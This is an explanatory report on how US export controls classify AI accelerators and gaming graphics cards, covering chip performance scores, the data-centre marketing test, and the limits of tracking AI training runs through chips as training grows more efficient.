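# Export controls on AI chips as a way to track powerful AI training, and their limits for consumer graphics cards

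## What are chip export controls, and what would it mean to track AI training with them?

Chip export controls are government rules that require sellers to get permission before sending certain computer chips abroad. The United States has applied such rules to the chips used for modern artificial intelligence since October 2022 and has changed them several times, most recently in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Their stated purpose is to keep powerful computing away from China's military and security services.

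Some researchers think control over the same chips could also help governments track AI training. Training a leading model takes a very large number of these chips, few companies make them, and a building full of them is hard to hide. A government that knew where the chips were might therefore know who was training powerful models. Whether export controls can provide that information depends on how developers make and run AI models, and on what a licence is.

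### Training, fine-tuning and inference

An AI model of the current kind is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, at every step. Large models have many billions of weights, and training sets their values. The developer feeds in an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, and the network computes a guess. Software then compares the guess with the right answer, works backwards through the chain to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. A training run repeats this over an enormous collection of examples. Training needs more compute than any other stage of development (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Compute means the amount of calculation a task takes, or the hardware capacity to do it. Engineers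 count the calculation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

Fine-tuning is training on a small scale. Somebody starts with a trained model and trains it further on a modest set of examples, such as a firm's support emails or thirty photographs of one face. The model already has the general skills, so fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training run.

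Inference means running the finished model on an input to get an answer, which leaves the weights unchanged. One answer costs little, but a company with millions of users runs many copies of the model at once, and its total bill can be very large. Anyone who has the weights and the model's code can run inference and fine-tune the model without having paid for the training.

All of this runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw video games. Drawing a frame means computing colours for millions of pixels, and since one pixel's colour seldom depends on another's, thousands of small processing units can work at the same time. Neural networks suit the same hardware because they mostly multiply big tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a separate sum. Sastry and colleagues trace the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers'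 first use of GPUs for training. Because GPUs have many uses, regulators can't tell from a sale alone what the buyer plans to do with the chip. NVIDIA, the leading maker, markets its H100 chip for training, inference and scientific simulation.

### Accelerators and gaming cards

The H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip designed for AI calculations and used mainly in data centres. It is no longer the newest, but other chips are still often compared with it. A consumer GPU is a graphics card for gaming and home computers, and it can also run and adapt AI models. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page describes the company's most powerful consumer GPU. The table compares this card with the H100, using TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils new GeForce RTX 5090, RTX 5080, RTX 5070 Ti* for the card's memory speed and launch price.

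| | H100 (AI accelerator) | RTX 5090 (consumer GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB |
| Speed of access to that memory | 3.35 TB per second | 1.79 TB per second |
| NVLink, a direct link to other GPUs | 900 GB per second | none |
| Maximum power draw | 700 watts | 575 watts |
| Price | tens of thousands of dollars | $1,999 at launch in 2025 |

Memory limits the size of the model. At the common precision of 16 bits a weight takes up two bytes, so 80 GB has room for about 40 billion weights and 32 GB for about 16 billion, with nothing left over for the calculation itself. Training is hungrier, because the software also has to store a correction for each weight and running averages of past corrections. With one widely used method that comes to roughly 16 bytes per weight, and a 32 GB card can then train only about two billion weights in full. (Fine-tuning can get round much of this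 by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on.)

Neither the H100 nor the RTX 5090 comes close to training a leading model by itself. Developers spread a large run over many chips, so the links between chips matter as much as the chips themselves. Each chip processes a share of the examples or holds a slice of the network, and the chips have to exchange results repeatedly. When the exchange is slow, expensive hardware sits idle. NVLink carries data between H100s about seven times as fast as PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer. The RTX 5090 has only PCIe, but this makes no difference to someone generating an image on a single card.

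Price is the least stable of the differences. By autumn 2026, a Tom's Hardware headline read *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. An H100 still costs several times as much as an RTX 5090 and is usually bought as part of a server with four or eight of them, while a private person can buy the gaming card in a shop.

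### What an export licence is

Most American exports need no licence. The starting point in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions* is that a person may go ahead with a transaction unless the regulations affirmatively require permission. Whether they do depends mainly on four facts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* puts as plain questions: what is the item, where is it going, who will receive it, and what will they do with it? (EAR stands for the Export Administration Regulations, the rulebook that BIS runs.)

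The exporter answers these questions, often without telling the government. A company looks up its product in the Commerce Control List and may classify it without asking BIS. It checks the destination against a chart of countries and the customer against lists of parties of concern. The general prohibition on sales for a forbidden use or to a forbidden user applies to a seller who acts "knowingly". If none of these checks shows that a licence is needed, the company ships the goods with the ordinary customs paperwork and files no licence application.

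A licence requirement can thus depend on the item, destination, end user or end use, and usually on some combination of these. The chip rule of October 2022 used all four. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to the control list. It required a licence to send these to China, and a licence for certain goods destined for a Chinese supercomputer. It also widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need special permission to receive US goods. Most applications to send the chips to China would face a "presumption of denial", which means they are refused unless the applicant can overturn it. Some foreign-made chips also fall under the rules, if their makers relied on American technology. Without that provision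 the controls would have little force, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips.

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls. According to the rule, China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. Its weapons designers were also using supercomputers for calculations on nuclear warheads and hypersonic missiles. BIS also cited a human rights concern, the use of AI to monitor and track citizens. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Alan Estevez, then the head of the agency, said the aim was to keep technology with military applications from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". BIS did not list supervising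 AI developers in general as a reason.

Older controls on chipmaking mostly depended on an American supplier knowing that its work would serve a weapons programme. Bureau of Industry and Security officials wrote that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries made it harder to tell which goods were meant for a forbidden use, so they extended the rule's licence requirement to cases where the supplier cannot determine the use. Controls on the chips themselves face the same problem, because a rule about end use is weak if nobody can observe how the chips are used. Refusing licences for a whole country avoids the need to observe this.

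### Denial, visibility and oversight

Arguments about chip controls often mix up three aims. Denial, the aim of the 2022 rule, means keeping chips from a rival. Visibility means knowing who holds the chips, where they are and who is using them. Oversight means knowing what those users are training and being able to set conditions on it or stop it.

Chips have physical and commercial features that support going further. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas a supplier can withhold chips and an inspector can count them. Large clusters draw conspicuous amounts of power, and a handful of firms dominate several steps in making the chips. The same researchers use "visibility" to cover everything from estimates based on public chip figures to monitoring what the chips compute. It seems better to treat these separately, because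 a regulator could have a complete register of the world's AI chips and still not know whether those in a given building were being used to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

A rule can also achieve one aim and do almost nothing for the others, as the newest American rule shows. A Chinese company that cannot import accelerators may still rent time on them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this route in November 2026 and announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the term officials there use for AI). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that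 provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That amount is roughly equivalent to 760 H100s.

Suppose a data-centre operator in Norway orders 5,000 H100s. If the exporter knows that the operator will rent 2,000 of them to a company from Shanghai, the exporter needs a licence, which BIS can refuse. If the operator plans to rent all 5,000 to a Norwegian start-up, this provision requires nothing, whatever the start-up plans to train. The licence requirement depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of compute. The model's purpose matters little, apart from an exception for commercial recommender systems, which pick what a shopper or viewer is offered next. The rule can therefore keep the chips from the Shanghai company, but BIS learns nothing from it about the Norwegian start-up's model.

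Export controls can also give BIS a record of chip sales without blocking them, as the same rule does in a small way. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction to BIS.

To track a training run through its chips, a regulator would need to know who bought the chips, whether the buyer still has them, where they are, whether they sit in one connected cluster, who is using the cluster, and whether the work is training. Even then, the regulator would know more about the size of the run than about the nature of the model. An export licence mostly helps with the first items on this list, and only when the chips are exported. A company that installs accelerators in Texas needs no export licence, however large the model it trains there.

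### A data centre and a home computer

The argument for watching chips is strongest for training runs that use tens of thousands of accelerators. NVIDIA publishes specifications for a site with 40,000 of its newer Rubin GPUs and a 100-megawatt power supply. Nobody could assemble that much hardware unnoticed, because the developer has to order from very few suppliers, secure a grid connection, and build or rent a data centre, and each step leaves records with other companies.

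A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or voice recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Its maker can take an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download for free, perhaps fine-tune it on some pictures of the victim, and run it on a gaming card at home. The whole computer needs a power supply of about 1,000 watts, a hundred-thousandth of what the large site draws. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 for fast image and video generation, and promotes the privacy of running AI models on one's own PC. There may be no export, rented server or training run of any size, only the ordinary retail sale of a graphics card.

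Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not cover this. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any such regime, partly to protect people's privacy, and they accept that specialised models with low compute needs can still be dangerous. The two cases are connected, however, because the weights on the home computer came from an earlier training run, possibly one on thousands of accelerators. Once the developer has published the weights, a person who wants to use them needs only hardware that can run them.

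## Which chips do the rules cover, and where do gaming cards fall?

On the Commerce Control List, entry 3A090 covers the AI chips themselves. Entry 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and other parts that contain them, so a company can't avoid the rules by shipping an H100 inside a server. Some products that contain these chips are classified under other entries, for instance because they also encrypt data. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added matching paragraphs to nine other entries to cover them.

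A chip's classification depends on its speed, its speed per square millimetre of silicon, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres, not on its type. The version of 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) includes graphics processors, vision processors and programmable chips among its examples. Even an ordinary central processor can need a licence if it is fast enough, according to *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

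### Scoring a chip

The measure of speed is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation computes A × B + C, the step that a neural network repeats most. Datasheets usually count it as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. An exporter can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet speed by the bit length of A or B, whichever is longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a chip that reaches 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both work out to a TPP of 4,800.

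AI chips tend to run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same score whichever speed the maker advertises. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. An H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, for a score of 4,288, and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 15,832, which is its TPP.

NVIDIA's chips can skip half the multiplications when a table of numbers has zeros in a certain regular pattern, and the company often advertises the doubled speed. The rules require the speed without this shortcut. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, which is the doubled speed for 4-bit numbers. Halving it gives 1,676, and multiplying that by four, for the four bits, gives 6,704. Someone who took the advertised speed as an 8-bit figure and multiplied it by eight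 would get 26,816 and wrongly conclude that a gaming card beats an H100.

| | Advertised speed, zeros skipped (trillions per second) | Speed that counts | Bit length | TPP | Area of the chip | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (fastest version) | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 |
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 661 | 8 | 5,285 | 609 mm² | 8.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 | 750 mm² | 8.9 |

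The last column, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. CSET describe it as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs and factories fit more calculation into the same space. The area includes only silicon with non-planar transistors, which in practice means manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres or below, and it excludes separate memory stacks. A maker therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

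TPP is a crude guide to how useful a chip is for training. The RTX 4090 has a higher TPP than the 4,992 of NVIDIA's A100, the accelerator that many developers used before the H100. But TPP doesn't account for the A100's larger memory or its much faster links to other chips. It also doesn't account for the precision of C, the running total. Training usually needs a 32-bit total, and with one the RTX 4090 performs about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for the A100.

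### Where the lines are

For a shipment to China, the same score can lead to different duties depending on what the maker built the chip for.

| What the seller has to do | Chip designed or marketed for data centres | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for a full licence | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Never under this entry |
| Notify BIS in advance | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | TPP of 4,800 or more |
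| Nothing under this entry | Anything lower | TPP below 4,800, at any density |

The H100 is far above the threshold for a full licence. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 would also be above it if NVIDIA sold them for data centres, but as gaming cards they need only a notification. A gaming card with a TPP below 4,800 is outside the entry altogether, and so is a computer built around it, because 4A090 and the related entries depend on the chip's status.

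These cut-offs come from the February 2025 text, which also required a licence for the fastest chips everywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced that requirement and withdrew it in November 2026 through the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule's summary mentions no change to the performance cut-offs or to the treatment of gaming chips.

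### Why BIS stopped measuring the links between chips

Under the original rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure nearly identical to TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. The second condition singled out chips suited to large training runs and excluded gaming cards, which lack such fast links. The RTX 4090, which went on sale the same month, therefore needed no licence, regardless of its speed.

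NVIDIA responded with the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 GB per second instead of 600. It later modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800. Both were legal to sell to China. They did AI arithmetic as fast as the original chips, and engineers can partly make up for slow links by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. In a January 2025 rule with the same title as the February text, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, one of the strongest open-weight models of the time, on 2,048 H800s.

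BIS dropped the link test in October 2023. According to CSET, officials probably also wanted to lower the speed limit to 1,600, because a buyer could make up for slower chips by using more of them. That change alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and many gaming cards, which the government did not want to control. The performance density test excludes the old chips. NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000, but it is a large chip with a density of only about 2.5, so this entry doesn't cover it. The density test also prevents makers from avoiding the controls by shrinking a powerful chip. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a full licence. Putting several small chips on one circuit board doesn't avoid the controls either, because the exporter has to score the whole board.

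The density test does not exempt gaming cards, because they use recent and efficient silicon. To spare them, BIS had to consider what the maker intended the chip for. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade law firm's summary of the October 2023 rule, lists an exemption for chips in consumer applications among the rule's main changes. Sellers still had to give notice to export a few of the fastest gaming cards, which they could export freely under the 2022 rule. NVIDIA told investors in October 2023 that the new rule covered the RTX 4090, along with the A100, H100 and several other data-centre products.

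NVIDIA also kept designing data-centre chips to the limits. Its next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just below the 2,400 and 3.2 at which a notification becomes necessary. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which matters a good deal for inference but affects neither measure. In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a licence anyway. When BIS set conditions in January 2026 for case-by-case review of certain sales to China, it limited memory speed as well as TPP.

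### Giving notice of a gaming card

A seller who wants to send an RTX 5090 to China can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. At least 25 days before shipping, the seller files a form with the card's TPP and density and a datasheet or similar document showing how the maker designed and marketed it. BIS then has 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence. If it doesn't object, the seller gets a confirmation number and can ship.

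One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same product to the same buyer, as long as the total stays within the quantity and value on the form. The seller also needs a written purchase order. These terms might suit a distributor with a known customer, but they are a poor fit for a product that thousands of shops sell to anonymous gamers. The exception also doesn't cover most sales that need a licence because of who the buyer is or how they will use the card.

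The duty to notify also covers shipments to Chinese companies outside China. When the rule was new, CSET gave the example of an RTX 4090 going to a Vietnamese subsidiary of Baidu, the Chinese search company, and concluded that the seller needed no licence. The wording that BIS adopted in April 2024 requires notice for any company headquartered in China, wherever the card is going. A companion exception allows resale inside China without notice, unless some other restriction applies to the buyer. BIS may therefore learn which Chinese distributor imported a batch of RTX 5090s but not who bought them next.

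### The cards NVIDIA made for China

In December 2023, NVIDIA introduced the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese gaming market rather than rely on notifications. The card has about 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090 and the same 24 GB of memory. NVIDIA advertised it at 1,177 trillion AI operations per second. Halving that figure and multiplying by eight gives a TPP of about 4,710, about 2% below the threshold.

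The RTX 5090 D followed in January 2025. This time NVIDIA cut only the advertised AI speed, from 3,352 trillion operations per second to 2,375 trillion, and left the cores and memory unchanged. The cut gave the card a TPP of 4,750. Reviewers found it about as fast in games as the ordinary RTX 5090. Chinese customers therefore lose AI performance but keep the graphics performance, which is roughly what an exemption for gaming should produce.

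In August 2025 NVIDIA replaced it with a version that had 24 GB of memory instead of 32, and memory bandwidth of 1.34 TB per second instead of 1.79. Neither change affects TPP, so the published cut-offs can't explain them. A likelier cause is a set of letters that BIS sent to chipmakers that spring. According to press reports, the letters required licences for chips with memory bandwidth of 1.4 TB per second or more, and the new card is just below that limit.

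The RTX 4090 D has a density of 7.7 and the first RTX 5090 D a density of 6.3, both above 5.92, and both cards have a TPP well over 1,600. If NVIDIA sold either card for data centres, it would need a full licence, which BIS would probably refuse. Under the published entry, the cards are off the list only because NVIDIA sells them to gamers.

### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

Buyers in China have used gaming cards for purposes other than gaming. In November 2023, days after the new rule took effect, hardware news sites reported on photographs from a Chinese forum that showed workshops taking apart large numbers of RTX 4090s. An RTX 4090 is too thick for most servers, and its fans blow hot air around inside the case. The workshops removed the graphics chip and the memory, soldered them to a slimmer board, and fitted a cooler that pushes the air out at the back. Several of these cards can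 fit side by side in one server.

Later conversions also increased the memory. By 2025 resellers were offering RTX 4090s with 48 GB instead of 24, enough to hold a model twice as large. That year Gamers Nexus, a video channel that reviews computer hardware, filmed a technician at a Chinese repair shop converting a card by moving its graphics chip to a new board with room for twice the memory.

The photographs, films and sales listings are good evidence that the trade exists and needs only a skilled technician and a modest workshop. Its size is hard to judge from them, and nobody has published a reliable count of converted cards. A server full of these cards is more likely to be used to run or fine-tune existing models than to train a leading one.

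NVIDIA tries to keep the gaming and data-centre markets apart by contract. Since late 2017, the licence for its gaming-card drivers, the software a computer needs to operate the card, has barred most use in data centres. The restriction supports NVIDIA's position that the cards are not data-centre products, but it does little to stop a workshop in Shenzhen that has no reason to comply with it.

### Is "marketed for data centres" a workable test?

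The test of how a chip is designed and marketed mostly works for a large company with a public catalogue. CSET expected BIS and companies' lawyers to look at whether the designer had included features specific to data centres, such as a socket for high-speed links, and at how press releases and datasheets present the product. Anyone can check these. NVIDIA would find it hard to sell a chip to cloud companies in volume without telling them that it was suitable for data centres. The exemption also has a performance ceiling. If NVIDIA sold the H100 as a gaming card, the chip's TPP would still be 15,832, and the seller would have to send BIS the datasheet and wait for a reply.

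The phrase "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" is vague in borderline cases, though. BIS published corrections to the rule in April 2024, but they did not clarify the phrase, according to *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump. A card for professional workstations is one awkward case, since the same card may end up under an engineer's desk or in a rack. Advertising a card for AI on home computers, as NVIDIA does with the RTX 5090, is apparently no problem in itself.

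A more serious weakness is that the test is a poor guide to what a chip can do. NVIDIA's L40S, a data-centre card, uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090, with more cores switched on and twice the memory. Its TPP is about 5,860, against 5,285 for the gaming card. Exporting the L40S to China requires a full licence, while the RTX 4090 requires a notification. A workshop can remove much of the difference between the cards by giving the RTX 4090 a new board and more memory.

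The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already stopped taking chip descriptions on trust in another part of the supply chain. Contract chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan build chips to other companies' designs, and BIS concluded in January 2025 that some customers might misstate how fast their chips would be. The factory often couldn't check, because its contract might forbid it to analyse the design file, or another firm might later combine several modest chips into one fast package. BIS therefore told factories to presume that an advanced chip is a data-centre chip above the limits. A factory can overcome the presumption with a statement from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, or by showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which the companies making and packaging the chip can verify. BIS kept this presumption in November 2026 and, as Morrison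 Foerster note, left some designers with fewer ways to overcome it.

A transistor count can't replace the marketing test for gaming cards. The chip in an H100 has 80 billion transistors, the one in an RTX 4090 has 76 billion, and the one in an RTX 5090 has 92 billion. Memory type would be a better dividing line, because the H100 uses stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, while gaming cards use cheaper, separate memory chips. But the L40S, a data center card, also uses the cheaper kind, so a rule based on memory wouldn't cover it. No single physical feature seems to separate NVIDIA's two product lines cleanly, which is a fair reason to consider how the company markets them.

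So the test works best for sorting products when the maker sells them. It can't control what buyers do afterwards, so BIS also needs rules about use, such as the November 2026 rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster describe that rule as applying to everything in 3A090 except memory chips, once the combined TPP exceeds 12 million. The RTX 5090 is in 3A090 despite being a gaming card, so a data centre outside China that rented about 1,800 of them to a Chinese company would appear to need a licence. The RTX 5090 D has about 70% of the RTX 5090's TPP and is not in 3A090, so a data centre could apparently rent out any number of those without reaching the limit.

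## Why does a powerful training run need so many chips, and will that last?

The amount of calculation in a training run depends mostly on how many weights the model has and how much data it learns from. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its guess, and in about twice as much arithmetic while the software works out the corrections. That comes to six FLOP per weight per token. A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP. (Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and then only those count.)

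An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. In a real run it spends much of its time waiting for numbers from memory or from other chips, so it might manage 40% of that. Engineers call this share utilisation. At 40%, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to get through 10^26 FLOP. A developer who wants the model sooner has to divide the work:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

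Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the run needs 10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6), or about 32,500 H100s.

The largest training runs are now well beyond that. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. This is the highest of the Epoch estimates published by Our World in Data.

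| Total FLOP | H100s for a 90-day run | H100s for a 180-day run | Power for the 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 1,630 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 16,300 | 41 MW |
| 9.4 × 10^26 (GPT-6 Astra) | 306,000 | 153,000 | 390 MW |

The power figures assume 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s and leave out cooling, storage and networking.

The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. NVIDIA's newer B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, which would reduce the GPT-6 Astra figure to about 122,000 chips. If the model can be trained in 8-bit arithmetic, that could halve the number. Developers can also use fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

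The formula can also be used to estimate a run's total computation from its chip-hours. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model took 2.79 million H800-hours in total, which is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. According to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, Epoch AI estimates many runs this way when the developer hasn't published a total. Even so, about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch's database have no computation figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

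### The case for governing AI through chips

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues used sums like these to argue for governing AI partly through its chips. Large clusters of chips are detectable, and the chips themselves are quantifiable, made by very few firms, and excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. Data and algorithms do much worse on most of these counts. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

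Big data centres have remained detectable. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye bought commercial satellite images and identified the type, size and number of the cooling units, which remove the heat that chips produce as they use electricity. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Coloured smears on some of the fans showed that they were turning. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside, and calculated that the equivalent of 81,000 H100s was in operation.

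That estimate is impressive for people with no access to the site, but its 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. The pictures also can't show whether the chips are training a model. Smaller sites are even harder to identify. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 4 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply without giving anyone a reason to photograph it. Sastry and colleagues warn that an operator could also hide a larger data centre underground or inside a factory.

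Chips are easy to count, and analysts usually add up different models as "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Like TPP, this measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter more and more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. A register based on speed alone would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

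The supply chain is still narrow, though less so at the design stage than it was. When Sastry and colleagues wrote their paper, NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines that TSMC relied on. NVIDIA now has a serious rival in the TPU, an accelerator that Google designs with Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined compute of 2 million H100s, double the TPU compute it shipped in the previous quarter. TSMC manufactures for both NVIDIA and Broadcom, so a regulator would still need to ask only a few companies for production figures.

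Excludability depends on who is trying to deny access to the chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer, but BIS can refuse a licence only for chips that need one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Most of it therefore needed no export licence to install, although American law could require reports on it in other ways.

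### The same capability on fewer chips

Tracking chips helps a regulator only as long as powerful models need a lot of hardware, and the amount needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Epoch AI compared the benchmark scores of leading models with the compute used to train them and estimated that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, if training a model took 32,500 H100s for 90 days, matching it in the same time would take about 5,400 a year later and 900 the year after that.

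Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) pointed out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that gains in compute efficiency help all developers at once. More people can afford to train a model of a given quality, which they called the access effect, and each developer gets a better model for the same money, which they called the performance effect. Suppose efficiency rises sixfold in a year. A company that could afford only a sixth of last year's leading run can now match last year's leading model. The leader also gets six times as much from each operation. If it also makes its run five times larger, roughly the yearly growth Epoch AI found for leading language models since 2020, its new model is trained with the equivalent of thirty times last year's compute.

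The company with the most chips tends to reach a new capability first, and others follow with less hardware. A government that monitored the largest clusters would get early notice of new capabilities and some time to prepare for their spread, but the monitoring would not show who had the same capabilities two years later.

Any fixed compute threshold, such as the 10^26 FLOP in some American AI laws, becomes outdated as training budgets grow and training becomes more efficient. Larger budgets push more models over the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to exceed 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Greater efficiency allows some very capable models to stay below it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with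 less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June.

A lower threshold would cover those models, but it would also cover runs that are harder to detect from outside, since a 10^25 FLOP run takes about 3,250 H100s for 90 days. It would also start becoming outdated immediately.

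More efficient training methods also weaken limits on hardware. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies from roughly 760 H100s. A customer just below that limit would need more than ten years to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP. After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, an equivalent model would take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same customer could train it in three and a half months. This assumes that the customer knows the new methods, but leading companies keep many of theirs secret, and Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

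McCandlish's disclosure surprised people who had counted on chips as a bottleneck. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if smaller clusters can exploit them too.

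Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates of Anthropic's runs, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods cut the requirement by a factor of three, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it. Nesov's figures are guesses, and in the same reply Nesov halved an earlier estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models, from 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000. But the point seems right for the next year or so, because a cluster of 32,500 H100s is hard to hide. The argument is much less reassuring over three or four years, unless efficiency gains slow a lot.

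### How soon a leading model's abilities reach one gaming card

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it takes before a single consumer GPU can run a model as good as the best in the world. It considered only open-weight models that fit in the card's memory. Users commonly compress each weight from 16 bits to about four, which lowers quality somewhat. Epoch calculated that an RTX 5090 could then hold a model of about 40 billion weights, with room for a text of 8,000 tokens. It fitted one trend line to the best of these small models and another to the best models of any size, then measured the time gap between the lines.

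| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions across many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between two answers) | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1, for instance, scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025 LG released EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights, which scored 74%.

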